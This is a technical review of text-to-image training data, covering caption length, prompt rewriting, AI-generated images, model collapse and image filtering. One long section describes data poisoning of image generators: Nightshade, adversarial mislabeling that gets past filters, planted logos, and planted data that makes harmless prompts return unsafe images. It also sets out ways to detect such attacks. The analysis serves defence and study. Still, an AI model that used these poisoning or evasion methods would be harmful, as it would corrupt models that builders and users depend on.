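Training on long captions makes the model worse on short prompts and better on rewritten ones. Zeng and colleagues rewrote the prompts using only a small language model, Qwen3-4B, which they instructed to keep every item the user had mentioned. The model trained only on short captions does poorly on the rewritten prompts, and its score drops by half when each prompt is repeated 20 times.

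Zeng and colleagues conclude that training only on long captions and rewriting the prompts works best. On these figures, a mixture with 60% long captions does as well as long captions alone on rewritten prompts, and more than twice as well on the original ones. If some users will bypass the rewriter, the mixture looks safer.

*Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) reports a similar test on 130 million images. The team trained three models with 1.2 billion parameters, one on brief captions, one on detailed captions, and one on an equal mixture, all written by GPT-4.1. The model trained on detailed captions did best on GenEval. The description of the test does not specify whether the prompts were rewritten first. If they were, the result agrees with Zeng and colleagues'. Otherwise the two results conflict, possibly because of the larger collection or the different captioner.

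Length is only a rough guide to how much a caption describes. *Harnessing Caption Detailness for Data-Efficient Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) instead scores captions by how much of the image they cover and how fully they describe each object. Training on the 20% of images whose captions scored highest gave better results on DPG-Bench than training on the full set or on a subset selected by caption length. The gain may not extend to short prompts, which DPG-Bench does not test.

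### Why general prompts are difficult, and what rewriting costs

*The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency* (Zhang, Courville and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model trained on detailed captions struggles with general prompts. Suppose the model has learned "white cat" and "black cat", and a user asks for "cat". The ideal estimate is a weighted average of the estimates for the two groups, as it is for good and bad images in a mixed training set. The weight on the white-cat estimate is the probability that the noisy image came from a white cat. The model has learned both estimates but not this weight. If it uses one half at every step, it produces something in between, like a grey cat.

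Going from general to specific is easier, because the model can approximately add up what it knows:

D(z; black dog) ≈ D(z) + [ D(z; black) − D(z) ] + [ D(z; dog) − D(z) ]

Zhang and colleagues tested this on points from four clusters that stood for white and black cats and dogs. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, to measure the mismatch with the correct distribution. At a guidance scale of 3, the mismatch was 23.78 for the general prompt and 0.93 for the specific one. Without guidance, the two were similar (1.20 and 1.51), so guidance caused most of the mismatch for the general prompt.

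If a prompt doesn't specify a cat's color, a language model can rewrite the prompt to add one, which sets how often the cat is white. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of rewriting on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5, using many expansions of each prompt. The images became more varied and scored higher for aesthetics. For short prompts, they could be more varied than real photographs. But they matched the original prompts less well, and more of them fell outside the range of the real images, probably because the language model added details that those images don't contain.

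Using only one expansion per prompt could remove the variety again. If the rewriter always describes a fluffy white cat, users who ask for a cat will get only white ones, whatever the training images show. An investigator can check for this by saving the rewritten prompts and testing the generator with and without rewriting. This may be hard for outsiders when the rewriter is part of the product. For example, *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a generator whose text encoder also rewrites prompts by default.

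Long prompts reduce the variety of images even without a repetitive rewriter. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues found this in four recent generators, including Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (*Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling*, 2025). They restored some of the variety by randomly varying the encoded prompt for each image, much as Chen and colleagues varied encoded captions during training. Varying the encoded prompt needs no retraining, so builders can try it on a finished model.

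## AI-generated images in the training set

Builders disagree about whether AI-generated images belong in a training set. Some run detectors to remove them, and others add millions of them on purpose. They are often talking about different situations:

- **Stray images.** A web crawler collects AI images along with photographs, and nobody knows which generator made them or how good they are.
- **A chosen set.** The builders add images from a strong generator that they know, usually to improve looks or to cover subjects that photographs lack.
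- **Repeated training.** Each model learns from the images that the previous model made, so errors can build up over several rounds.

### Stray images and the "plastic" look

Meituan's LongCat team trained a 6-billion-parameter generator on 1.2 billion images. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* says that even a small share of AI-generated images gave outputs a "plastic" or "greasy" texture, and that these images made the model improve faster at first but limited how realistic later fine-tuning could make it. The team therefore built its own detector and removed the images it flagged.

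The report bases its claim about the texture problem on the team's experiments. But its sections on data and training do not give the share of AI images, the detector's error rates, or scores for models trained with and without those images. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* publishes scores with and without a different filter, so such a comparison is feasible.

The finished LongCat model doesn't show whether AI images in the pretraining set cause the fault, because the team also took other steps to correct it. In the last stage of training, it rewarded the generator for pictures that an AI-image detector classified as real, which could have improved the texture regardless of what the pretraining set contained. It also limited illustrations and cartoons to about 0.5% of the pretraining images, having found that too many of them harmed realism. The team still used some AI images in later training,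 generating pictures of rare subjects for the middle stage and using hand-picked AI images for fine-tuning.

*From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar policy at Alibaba. The team removed images that a classifier confidently labelled as AI-generated, on the grounds that such images may contain hidden artefacts that limit the quality a generator can reach. The paper reports no experiment on this choice. The team did generate images when it could not find enough real ones to fix a weakness in the model.

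The claim about texture is plausible. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that a generator's autoencoder alone removes much of the fine detail from an image, so a model that trains on other generators' images could learn to render skin and fabric as smooth. However, the new model's own autoencoder loses some of that detail anyway.

Even a clear improvement after filtering would not prove that AI images were the cause of the problem. *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for testing AI-image detectors, warns that a detector can learn to rely on sharpness or attractiveness if the real and generated images in its training set differ in those respects. Such a detector would also flag heavily retouched photographs, and removing those could make outputs look less like plastic even if the collection contained no AI images.

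### A chosen set: the i1 experiments

Zeng and colleagues trained i1 on 168 million images, 5.2% of which came from three AI-generated datasets. These datasets contain 5.9 million images from FLUX, 1.6 million from GPT-Image and 1.2 million from Midjourney. The other images came from seven datasets of real images and two of images with writing in them.

To see what each group contributes, the paper compares models trained without the real images, without the AI images and without the images of writing. Leaving out the real images lowered the score on DPG-Bench, and leaving out the AI images lowered the score on PRISM-Bench, which rates how attractive the images are as well as how closely they follow the prompt. The paper shows these scores only in a chart.

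This is weaker evidence for AI images than it seems. PRISM-Bench and the FLUX dataset come from the same paper, so the benchmark may favour the kind of picture in the dataset. Neither benchmark is designed to measure whether skin looks like plastic, so the experiment doesn't test the LongCat team's claim.

Zeng and colleagues next varied how often the model trained on each dataset. By default, they weighted each dataset by its number of images, so the largest, the photo collection YFCC100M, had 58% of the total weight. They then capped the weights at four different levels. The lowest cap gave all twelve datasets equal weight and worked well overall. They also tried removing the weakest datasets of real images one by one. The table shows the scores and the share of AI images implied by the weights.

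| Training mix | Share of AI images | DPG-Bench | PRISM-Bench | LongText-Bench (writing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by size | 5% | 84.66 | 56.4 | 0.211 |
| Equal weights, 12 datasets | 25% | 85.14 | 58.2 | 0.335 |
| Without iNaturalist | 27% | 85.56 | 58.7 | 0.384 |
| Also without Megalith | 30% | 85.13 | 59.0 | 0.438 |
| Also without Places | 33% | 85.18 | 57.9 | 0.453 |

Weighting the datasets equally made AI images almost five times as common, bringing them to a quarter of the training set, and all three scores rose. The AI images may not have caused the increase, because the share of images with writing also rose from 10% to 17%, and YFCC100M's share fell to 8%. Still, the AI images did not ruin the model by these measures. iNaturalist, which consists of real photographs from a narrow field, was the only dataset whose removal improved every score. Giving any single dataset three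 or five times the weight of the others did not beat equal weighting.

The number of different images had little effect on benchmark scores. Zeng and colleagues cut each of the eleven remaining datasets to 400,000 images, so the model trained on 4.4 million different images instead of about 88 million. DPG-Bench fell from 85.56 to 84.67 and PRISM-Bench from 58.7 to 57.7. A chosen set of AI images may therefore not need to be large.

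AI-generated images made up an even larger share of the final stage of i1's training, at 1024 by 1024 pixels. Only five of the datasets were suitable for this stage, and three of them are AI-generated. With the datasets weighted equally, 60% of the images in this stage came from other generators.

The finished model, i1, has 3 billion parameters and scored 70.1 on PRISM-Bench, compared with 66.1 for HiDream-I1 (17 billion) and 73.9 for Qwen-Image (20 billion). Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that its pictures look noticeably worse than those of leading models. The AI-generated images in its training set could be one reason, but i1 is also smaller than most of those models and was not trained with reinforcement learning.

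The i1 results and the LongCat team's claim are therefore compatible. Training on AI images could help a model follow prompts and compose attractive scenes while also making the surfaces in its pictures too smooth. Hugging Face's comparison of photographs with Midjourney pictures, described in the section on training experiments, also had mixed results.

The quality of the source generator probably matters too. *Diff-Aid* (2026) describes a small add-on for FLUX, trained on a filtered mixture of real images and images generated by FLUX and Kolors. The add-on raised FLUX's HPSv3 preference score from 10.42 to 10.84. When the training set also included poorer images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score rose only to 10.74, about a quarter less gain. Images from an outdated generator may still be useful if the model trains on them only at high noise levels, as the section on blurred and damaged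 images explains.

### Repeated training: from new images to copies

Image generators that are repeatedly trained on AI-generated images can get worse, a decline researchers call model collapse. In 2023, Matyáš Boháček and Hany Farid gave one of the first demonstrations with a text-to-image generator by retraining Stable Diffusion on its own output. According to Boutet de Monvel's *Model Collapse* (2026), the pictures for the prompt "older hispanic man" got visibly worse with each round. That generator is now several generations old, and the experiment does not show how current training sets affect output.

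Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, looked more closely at what goes wrong. They trained small diffusion models on between 1,024 and 32,768 images from CIFAR-10. Each model generated a new training set of the same size, and the next model learned from that set alone, starting from scratch. After every round they computed a generalization score:

GS = average over generated images x of [ distance from x to the nearest training image ]

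The distance is between the images' features from DINOv2, a later version of DINO. A low score means the generated images are close to copies.

Models trained on 32,768 images drew new pictures at first, but after several rounds they only reproduced their training images. With 1,024 images, the models copied the training images from the start. The score fell almost exponentially, and more slowly for larger training sets.

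Shi and colleagues attribute the change to falling entropy, which here measures how spread out the training images are. Their estimate depends on the distance from each training image to its nearest neighbour in the set:

entropy = constant + (d/N) · Σ log( distance to nearest neighbour )

where N is the number of images and d the number of dimensions. Entropy fell sharply from round to round, while the overall variance of the images fell only slightly. The images were still spread over about the same range but had gathered into many tight clusters. Such a set contains less information than its size suggests, so a model can memorise it more easily. Across all rounds and sizes, the entropy of the training set had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the generalization score.

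Some of this correlation follows from the definitions. Suppose each training image is about 20 units from its nearest neighbour, and a perfect model draws new images from the same distribution. The generated images will also be about 20 units from their nearest training images. If the distance between neighbouring training images shrinks to 5 units, the score falls to about 5, even though the model copies no more than before. Dividing the score by the typical distance between neighbouring training images would correct for this. The side-by-side pictures in the paper are better evidence of copying, because the later outputs look the same as their nearest training images.

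### Choosing training images that are far apart

If crowding causes the copying, spreading the training images out should slow it. Shi and colleagues propose a greedy selection that starts with one random image from the available pool, then repeatedly adds the image farthest from everything already chosen until the set is large enough. A less strict version accepts any image beyond a threshold distance and lowers the threshold when it runs out of candidates.

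They also tested a more realistic kind of repeated training, in which the pool keeps the original real images and everything generated since. In one comparison, random selection from this pool gave an FID of 75.7 by the eighth round, and greedy selection gave 44.7.

The method may work here partly because it finds real images, which tend to lie outside the clusters. For a dataset of faces, real photographs made up 65% of the eighth training set, compared with 12.5% under random selection. But selection also helped in a test on generated images alone. Training on all of them gave an FID of 49.5, while keeping 80% lowered it to 38.2 and keeping 20% raised it to 56.0.

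Selecting the images farthest from all others is riskier on a web collection than on CIFAR-10, because those images include corrupted files and planted images as well as rare subjects. Anyone building a training set this way would need to remove the corrupted and planted images first.

Another of their experiments comes close to a controlled test of stray images. Model A trained on 32,768 real images. Model B trained on 40,000 images drawn at random from a pool that combined model A's training set with 10,000 images model A had generated and 10,000 new real ones. Model B had about 32,400 real images, nearly as many as model A, plus about 7,600 generated ones.

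| Model | Training images | FID |
|---|---|---|
| A | 32,768 real | 28.0 |
| B | 40,000 at random, about 19% generated | 30.8 |
| C | 40,000 chosen for distance | 27.5 |

Adding the generated images made the result worse, even though the number of real images hardly changed. The table gives only one value per model, and the small gap between A and C could be due to chance. Model A was a weak generator of tiny images, so images from a leading generator might do less harm.

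Guidance speeds up the loss of variety. When Shi and colleagues used it in repeated training on handwritten digits, the images of each digit soon became nearly identical. People make almost all AI images in circulation with strong guidance, so the ones a crawler collects are probably less varied than you would expect from a test without guidance.

### When learning survives

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, prove that repeated training can still converge on the true distribution if new real data keeps arriving. In their setting, every round adds a batch of new real images and a batch from the current model, and the next model trains on everything collected so far. The share of real images in each round's additions is α. They assume that a model trained on n clean images has an error of at most M/nᵖ, where a larger p means faster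 learning. After t rounds, the error is then at most of order

t^(−min(p, α))

with an extra factor of log t if p and α are equal.

A short argument shows why α appears. Real images contribute no error, and each batch of generated images contributes the error of the model that made it. If e_t is the error after round t, then

e_t ≤ (1 − α) · (average of all earlier errors) + (error from learning on finitely many images)

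If the last term is small, an error that shrinks as t^(−α) fits this exactly. Its average over the first t rounds is about t^(−α)/(1 − α), and multiplying by 1 − α gives t^(−α) again.

However, convergence can be extremely slow. If half of each round's new images are real, halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. If a tenth are real, it takes 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) times as many. And if the real images always come from the same skewed source, the models converge on that skewed distribution.

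The proof assumes that the generated images follow the distribution that the model has learned, but guidance makes them less varied. If guidance shifts every batch by a distance b, the argument above shows only that the error falls to about (1 − α)b/α, not to zero. That is 0.11b if 90% of the new images are real, but 9b if 10% are. Wang, Niu and Li point out that people also select and edit AI images before publishing them, which their theory leaves out.

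They tested the idea with a diffusion model on the MNIST handwritten digits. Over 300 rounds, the model trained on 300 images at a time, some real and some generated by its previous version. FID improved steadily only when each round included new real images, and without any, the model collapsed. The model kept its weights from one round to the next, whereas in the theorem it retrains on the whole accumulated collection.

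These results are compatible with those of Shi and colleagues, whose main experiments added no new real images after the first round. Together, the results suggest that continuing to add enough new photographs matters more than the total number of AI images.

### Which situation applies, and how to test it

Source records are the best guide. If the builders downloaded a dataset of Midjourney pictures, they have a chosen set. For images from a web crawl, upload dates help check the detector. Almost no images uploaded before 2021 came from text-to-image generators, so nearly every flag among them is a false alarm. Suppose a detector flags 2% of these older images and 6% of recent ones, and catches 90% of AI images in a separate test. By the correction formula from the section on comparing the training set with the target, about (0.06 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) = 4.5% of the recent images are AI-generated.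 The builders should repeat the estimate for each subject, because the share could be far higher for fantasy art than for kitchens.

To test whether stray images cause the plastic look, the builders can train on four sets of equal size:

| Training set | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Photographs from before 2021 | Baseline |
| 5% replaced by AI images of the same subjects | Effect of AI images |
| 5% passed through another generator's autoencoder | Effect of lost fine detail alone |
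| 5% replaced by heavily retouched photographs | Effect of polished pictures in general |

For the second set, the builders can write a prompt for each photograph they replace and generate an image from that prompt, much as *REALIS* did. The LongCat team claims that AI images speed up early training but lower the final quality. Stopping early could therefore make AI images look helpful, so the builders have to compare the models at several checkpoints, then fine-tune them all on the same photographs and compare them again.

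Texture needs to be measured separately. *TRIG* (2026) measures it with a network trained to judge textures. The network gives lower scores to regions that the researchers had blurred, so it would also penalise a model whose images are merely blurry. Another check is to train a classifier to separate the model's images from photographs. *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (2026) does this after blurring, shrinking or compressing both kinds of image in the same way. As a control, it also trains the classifier on two random halves of the real images. If the classifier can identify a model's images at full detail but not after a light blur, the difference is in the texture.

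To test a chosen set of AI images, the builders should replace it with the same number of real images of the same subjects, captioned by the same model. The benchmark should be unrelated to the AI dataset. If no real images of a subject exist, the fair comparison is with a model trained without images of it.

Repeated training is mainly a concern for builders whose new training sets include images from their own earlier models. A company that keeps a compact record of every image it generates can search a new crawl for matches. If it finds many, it can run two chains of repeated training, each at least three rounds long, at the guidance scale its users use. One chain gets new photographs in every round, and the other reuses the original ones. If variety falls only in the chain without new photographs, the company should focus on collecting photographs rather than building a stricter detector.

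## Images planted to change what a prompt produces

Some people deliberately put unsuitable images into training sets so that a model trained on them draws the wrong thing for a particular prompt. Security researchers call this data poisoning. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) explains that older attacks typically needed planted examples to make up nearly 20% of the training set, which seemed to rule them out for generators trained on hundreds of millions of images. The paper's own attack changed what SDXL, then the newest version of Stable Diffusion, drew for a chosen prompt, using fewer than 100 planted images.

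### Few training pairs mention any one concept

An attacker who wants to change what a model draws for "dragon" only has to compete with the training pairs whose captions mention dragons or something similar, because only those count towards the per-prompt contamination. Shan and colleagues measured how often concepts occur in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a web-crawled collection of about 600 million pairs. More than 92% of the concepts each occurred in less than 0.04% of the captions, or fewer than 240,000 pairs. Popular subjects were rare too. "Dragon", one of the most common words in Midjourney prompts, occurred in 0.049% of the captions.

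Builders often update a finished model on a smaller batch of new images. A hundred planted images would be a tiny minority among 240,000, but in an update their effect depends mainly on how many clean pairs are in that batch. Shan and colleagues tested this by further training Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd IF on 100,000 clean pairs (50,000 according to the paper's appendix) plus the planted ones. A concept that occurs in 0.04% of captions has about 40 clean pairs in a batch of 100,000, so 100 planted pairs would make up 71% of the pairs that mention it. They trained a fourth, smaller model from scratch on a million pairs.

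These experiments don't show that 100 images could corrupt a concept during pretraining on 600 million pairs. Whether they could depends on whether the effect is driven by the number of planted images or by their share of the training data, and the evidence from other kinds of bad data is mixed. The share seemed to matter more for unsafe images, but the attack on language models needed about the same number of examples at every size.

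For *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), researchers trained a CLIP model on 400 million image-text pairs after replacing 1,000 of the images, or 0.00025%. The model misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time. This is only indirect evidence about generators, because CLIP doesn't generate images, and making a model mislabel one image is easier than changing a whole concept.

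### What Nightshade did to the models

Nightshade images look normal to people and have correct captions, but they contain faint alterations that teach the model features of a different subject. Shan and colleagues tested the attack on 121 objects and styles. People rated how accurately the prompt described the generated images. The researchers also used CLIP to classify each image, and counted the attack as a success if CLIP identified the substitute subject. With 50 planted images, the attack succeeded 70–80% of the time by the CLIP measure.

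The damage spread to related concepts. The table shows the results for SDXL, with concepts grouped by how far their CLIP text encodings are from the attacked concept's.

| Distance from the attacked concept | Average number of concepts | Success with 100 planted images | With 200 | With 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
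| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

An attack on "dog" would therefore also affect "puppy" and "wolf", even if no planted caption contained those words. A filter that searches captions or prompts only for the attacked word would miss the effect on related words.

With 100 planted images, the attack's average success rate over all 2,000 concepts is about 6.1%, barely above the 5% it would be if every concept had behaved like the distant ones. A builder who looked only at that average would miss the 19 concepts that mostly produce the wrong subject.

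Attacking many concepts together had a different effect. SDXL's images got worse even for prompts that nobody had attacked:

| Model | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL without planted images | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 concepts attacked | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 concepts attacked | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 concepts attacked | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| Random noise instead of images | 0.20 | 49.4 |

When 500 concepts were attacked, SDXL scored hardly better than random noise. To explain this, Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, model training as matching a network of related words to a network of related visual features. They prove that this matching gets harder as more concepts are attacked. Eventually the generator links ordinary words to features that don't correspond to anything.

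Causing such a collapse takes many planted images. At only 50 per concept, attacking 500 concepts would take 25,000, a fifth of an update that also contains 100,000 clean pairs. Ordinary benchmarks would also reveal the damage immediately, so builders could discard the update. Builders are much more likely to miss an attack on a single concept.

### Protecting artists, and the objections

Shan and colleagues propose Nightshade as a defence for artists and other image owners. Websites can ask crawlers not to collect their pictures, but some crawlers ignore the request. Ignoring it becomes riskier if the pictures might damage a model trained on them. According to the University of Cambridge, people have downloaded Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that hides an artist's style, almost nine million times in total.

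One objection is that artists may rely on protection that doesn't work. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that finds and removes the alterations, and TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) calls the protection false. The researchers say they want to warn artists and encourage better tools.

Another objection is that planted images also worsen results for people who use the model for unrelated work, not just for the companies that ignored the artists. Someone with other motives could also exploit the same weakness. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025) shows that planted data can make a model respond to harmless prompts, such as "a photo of a cat", with unsafe images. The attack also affected similar prompts, which made it easier to notice.

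### Do planted images still work?

Recaptioning with an AI model corrects a wrong caption, such as "cat" on an ordinary photograph of a statue. It doesn't help against Nightshade, because Nightshade images already have correct captions.

Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, tested images altered so that a captioning model mislabels them, for example by describing a statue as a cat. The captioners made the intended mistake on 71% to 93% of the images. The researchers then fine-tuned three generators on 12,500 image-caption pairs. Prompts for the 25 attacked concepts produced something else 95% of the time in Stable Diffusion 2.1, 94% in SDXL and 99% in FLUX, compared with 9% in a clean Stable Diffusion 2.1.

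The 125 images planted for each of 25 concepts made up a quarter of the fine-tuning set, far more than a builder would expect from a web crawl. But planting only 25 images per concept, or 5% of the set, still produced a failure rate of 58%.

They also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, 2.5% of them planted, and the model failed on 97% of prompts for the attacked concepts. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the same share of wrong captions improved the output. The models and datasets differ, but a likely reason for the opposite results is that Chen and colleagues spread their errors at random, while the planted pairs all targeted 25 concepts.

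Simple defences worked until the researchers altered the images again to get past them:

| Defence | Original planted images | Images altered to evade the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing images before captioning | 0% get the wrong caption | 89% get the wrong caption |
| Removing pairs with a low CLIP score | 100% removed | 6% removed |
| Removing pairs with a high training loss | 45% removed | not reported |
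| Removing images with a low aesthetic score | 6% removed | not reported |

The three removal methods also discarded 5% of the clean pairs. The evasion results assume an attacker who knows exactly which defence the builder uses, so they are a worst case.

It is less clear whether Nightshade images made for older generators affect current ones. Shan and colleagues reported that images made with one of their four models also worked against the others. Wu and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, write that such images probably have little effect on models other than the one they were made for. The test on FLUX used wrongly captioned images rather than Nightshade images, so it doesn't settle the question.

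### Finding and removing the alterations

Foerster and colleagues trained LightShed on images they had altered with the publicly available tools. It recognised 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged none of the clean ones. In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) explain that detection is possible because the alterations, though faint to people, follow regular patterns tied to the content of the picture. Using Glaze and Nightshade on the same image makes the patterns easier to detect, so an artist who adds both for safety may make the image less safe.

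A detector that raises no false alarms on 10,000 clean images could still have a true false-alarm rate of 0.03%, which would mean 30,000 false alarms among 100 million clean images. A collection with no planted images could therefore appear to contain thousands. A detector trained on images from today's tools may also miss images from new ones.

General-purpose software can remove many alterations without information about how they work. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, gave protected images to ordinary image-editing models with prompts such as "Denoise this image". This defeated six protection schemes, and newer, larger models worked better. The six did not include Nightshade, but they did include Mist, another tool for artists, and the method outperformed LightShed on Mist.

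Cleaning a whole collection this way can remove fine detail, because every image passes through another generator, and it can be slow. Wu and colleagues needed over 26 days on one older GPU to clean 50,000 images with a similar method, or about 45 seconds per image. At that speed, 168 million images would take about 2.1 million GPU-hours. Removing the artists' images takes less computing time and respects their wish to stay out of the training set.

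### How planted data shows itself

The typical sign of planted images is a sharp failure on one subject and closely related subjects, while average scores look normal. A subject that is merely rare in the training set is more likely to be drawn badly or to vary from image to image. If "cow", "calf" and "bull" all reliably produce sunflowers, a gap in the training set is probably not the cause.

The training pairs can provide further evidence, but what to look for depends on what someone planted:

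| Planted pairs | Does a second captioner disagree with the caption? | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images with wrong captions | Yes | Captions |
| Nightshade images with correct captions | No | Alteration detector, generated images |
| Images altered to mislead one captioner | Usually | Captions from a different model |
| Images with a small added logo | Often not | Many images side by side |

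The second captioner has to be a different model from the one that wrote the captions. In Wu and colleagues' tests, fewer than 1% of the standard images misled a captioner they weren't made to fool. A stronger version misled LLaVA 73% of the time, CogVLM 19%, Microsoft's commercial captioner 42%, and Google's 45%.

Comparing captions may work better than choosing between them. Wu and colleagues had three captioners describe each image. When they picked one of the three captions more or less at random, 38% of the planted images got the wrong caption. That is close to one in three, which suggests that usually only one captioner was wrong. When they instead picked the caption with the highest CLIP score, 99% of the planted images got the wrong caption, because the images had been altered to raise that score. Flagging every image on which the captioners named different subjects would probably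 have caught most of the planted images, although the paper did not test this.

Logos require a different check because adding a small logo to a picture of a mug doesn't change the picture's subject. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes how logos planted in training images can appear in generated images without any trigger word in the prompt. FLUX drew the logo in 24% of its images after training on one such collection and in 34% after training on another. Filters that judge one image at a time struggle to detect these logos, but GPT-4o could find the repeated logo when the researchers showed it several images together and asked what they had in common.

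### A detection routine

The builders can **check each concept** by listing the subjects that users ask for, generating ten images of each, and having a classifier name the main subject. If a sound model gets 9% of images wrong, as the clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 did, and the builders flag every concept with at least six wrong images out of ten, chance alone would flag about 0.2 concepts in 2,000. An attack with an 85% success rate would be flagged 99% of the time, and one with a 58% success rate would be flagged 58% of the time. For each flagged concept, the builders then generate new images and test related words. They should also look at the images in groups to find repeated logos.

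Running the same prompts, seeds and settings on an earlier version of the model helps separate new failures from concepts that fail in every version because they are hard to draw or the classifier recognises them poorly. If the old model draws cows and the new one draws sunflowers, the images added since then are the first thing to check. A change of text encoder or captioner can also break a concept, so the builders have to rule that out. The comparison can't reveal a fault that both versions share.

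The builders collect the new training pairs whose captions resemble the failing prompts, group them by website and uploader, and recaption them with a second model. They should also check whether the files have changed, because many collections are lists of web addresses, and the image at an address can change after someone has written its caption. If the list includes a digital fingerprint of each original file, software can reject any file that no longer matches.

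The builders can remove the suspect source and retrain the model. If the fault arose in an update, they can return to the version saved before it and repeat only the update without that source, which takes far less computing than repeating pretraining. They also need a control run that instead leaves out the same number of similar images from other sources.

Removing one source at a time can make harmful sources look harmless. Suppose five websites each supplied 25 planted images. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, going from 125 planted images to 100 lowered the failure rate only from 95% to 89%, so removing any one site would seem to make almost no difference. It is safer to remove all the suspect sites together, confirm that the concept recovers, and then restore them one by one.

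## Blurred, damaged and off-subject images, and whether to remove them

Most unsuitable images in a web crawl got there by accident. People upload photographs that are out of focus, save them with heavy compression, or scan pages that are mostly white. Developers can remove such images, write captions that mention the flaws, train on each image only at noise levels that hide its flaw, or give images that fit poorly less weight.

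### How much harm they do

The harm depends heavily on how badly the images are damaged. Daras and colleagues left a tenth of CIFAR-10 sharp, blurred the rest, and trained diffusion models on all the images, treating them as equally good. For comparison, they trained a model on the sharp tenth alone.

| Training images | FID |
|---|---|
| Sharp tenth alone | 8.79 |
| Sharp tenth, the rest with a blur of 0.4 pixels | 2.47 |
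| Sharp tenth, the rest with a blur of 0.6 pixels | 11.42 |
| Sharp tenth, the rest with a blur of 0.8 pixels | 28.26 |
| Sharp tenth, the rest with a blur of 1.0 pixel | 45.32 |

With the lightest blur, the benefit of having ten times as many images far outweighs the slight damage. At 0.6 pixels, the blurred images already do more harm than good. All four mixed sets had the same contamination rate, 90%, so nobody could have used that rate to predict which of them would help.

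Unfiltered web images cause more specific faults. In *LACON*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on 110 million unfiltered public images, and some of its pictures had watermarks or blank strips along the edges. The strips probably come from training images with large empty areas. Another of their models, which has a setting for how much information a picture contains, drew similar blank areas when the setting was low.

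Off-subject images are a bigger problem when developers fine-tune a model for a single subject. All the images usually share one prompt, so each off-subject image trains the model to associate that prompt with the wrong content.

In *Improving Diffusion Models's Data-Corruption Resistance using Scheduled Pseudo-Huber Loss*, Khrapov, Popov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on seven sets of 6 to 17 images, such as photographs of one cat or pictures by one artist. They replaced 45% of each set with unrelated images and measured how similar the outputs were to the clean images, on a scale where 1 means identical. The unrelated images lowered similarity by 0.20 on average, but the drop ranged from zero for a toy to 0.42 for one illustrator's style.

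### Removing them

Developers usually remove blurred, damaged and off-subject images. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes seven stages of filtering. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes filters that start out loose and become stricter as training moves to higher resolutions, which makes sense because shrinking a photograph hides much of its blur. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) reports using an AI model to score every image, discarding those with illegible text or a poor match to the prompt, and then keeping the top 70% of the rest by aesthetic score.

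Liang and colleagues tested how strict a filter should be. They filtered their 110 million images by aesthetic score, watermarks, sharpness, brightness and entropy, a measure of how much information an image contains. They then trained the same 1.6-billion-parameter generator on each resulting set.

| Share of images kept | GenEval | DPG-Bench | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.583 | 73.4 | 14.0 |
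| 30% | 0.621 | 73.6 | 13.7 |
| 50% | 0.645 | 74.5 | 13.4 |
| 65% | 0.680 | 76.1 | 13.1 |
| 80% | 0.675 | 75.8 | 13.5 |
| 100% | 0.670 | 75.4 | 13.5 |

Keeping 65% of the images gave the best scores, but they were only slightly better than with no filtering. This GenEval test used only 533 prompts, so a 0.01 difference could easily be due to chance. The damage from strict filtering is much clearer. Repetition may explain part of it, since training on 5% of the images used each one about 56 times, compared with about three times for the full set.

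Even the 65% filter seems to have made the model worse at drawing some rare subjects. In pictures shown by Liang and colleagues, it draws subjects such as a morpho butterfly and mineral terraces less well than a model trained on all the images. These are single examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

### The filter that removed the writing

*MOSS-Image Technical Report* shows how a filter can damage one of a generator's skills while leaving others almost intact. The team started from ReLAION, a cleaned version of the LAION web collection, removed duplicates and recaptioned the images. They then trained one small generator on the resulting dataset and another on only the images that passed an additional filter. Both runs lasted 1.6 million steps at 256 by 256 pixels.

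| | Without the additional filter | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1.18 billion | 513 million |
| DPG-Bench | 82.42 | 82.41 |
| GenEval | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| OneIG | 0.436 | 0.348 |
| Text score within OneIG | 0.524 | 0.118 |
| Distance from real images (lower is better) | 2.41 | 3.22 |

The team concludes that filtering lowered overall quality, but most of the clear evidence concerns writing in the images. OneIG averages five scores, for prompt alignment, text, reasoning, style and diversity. The text score fell by 0.406, which alone lowers the average by 0.081. The average fell by 0.088, so the other four scores together hardly changed.

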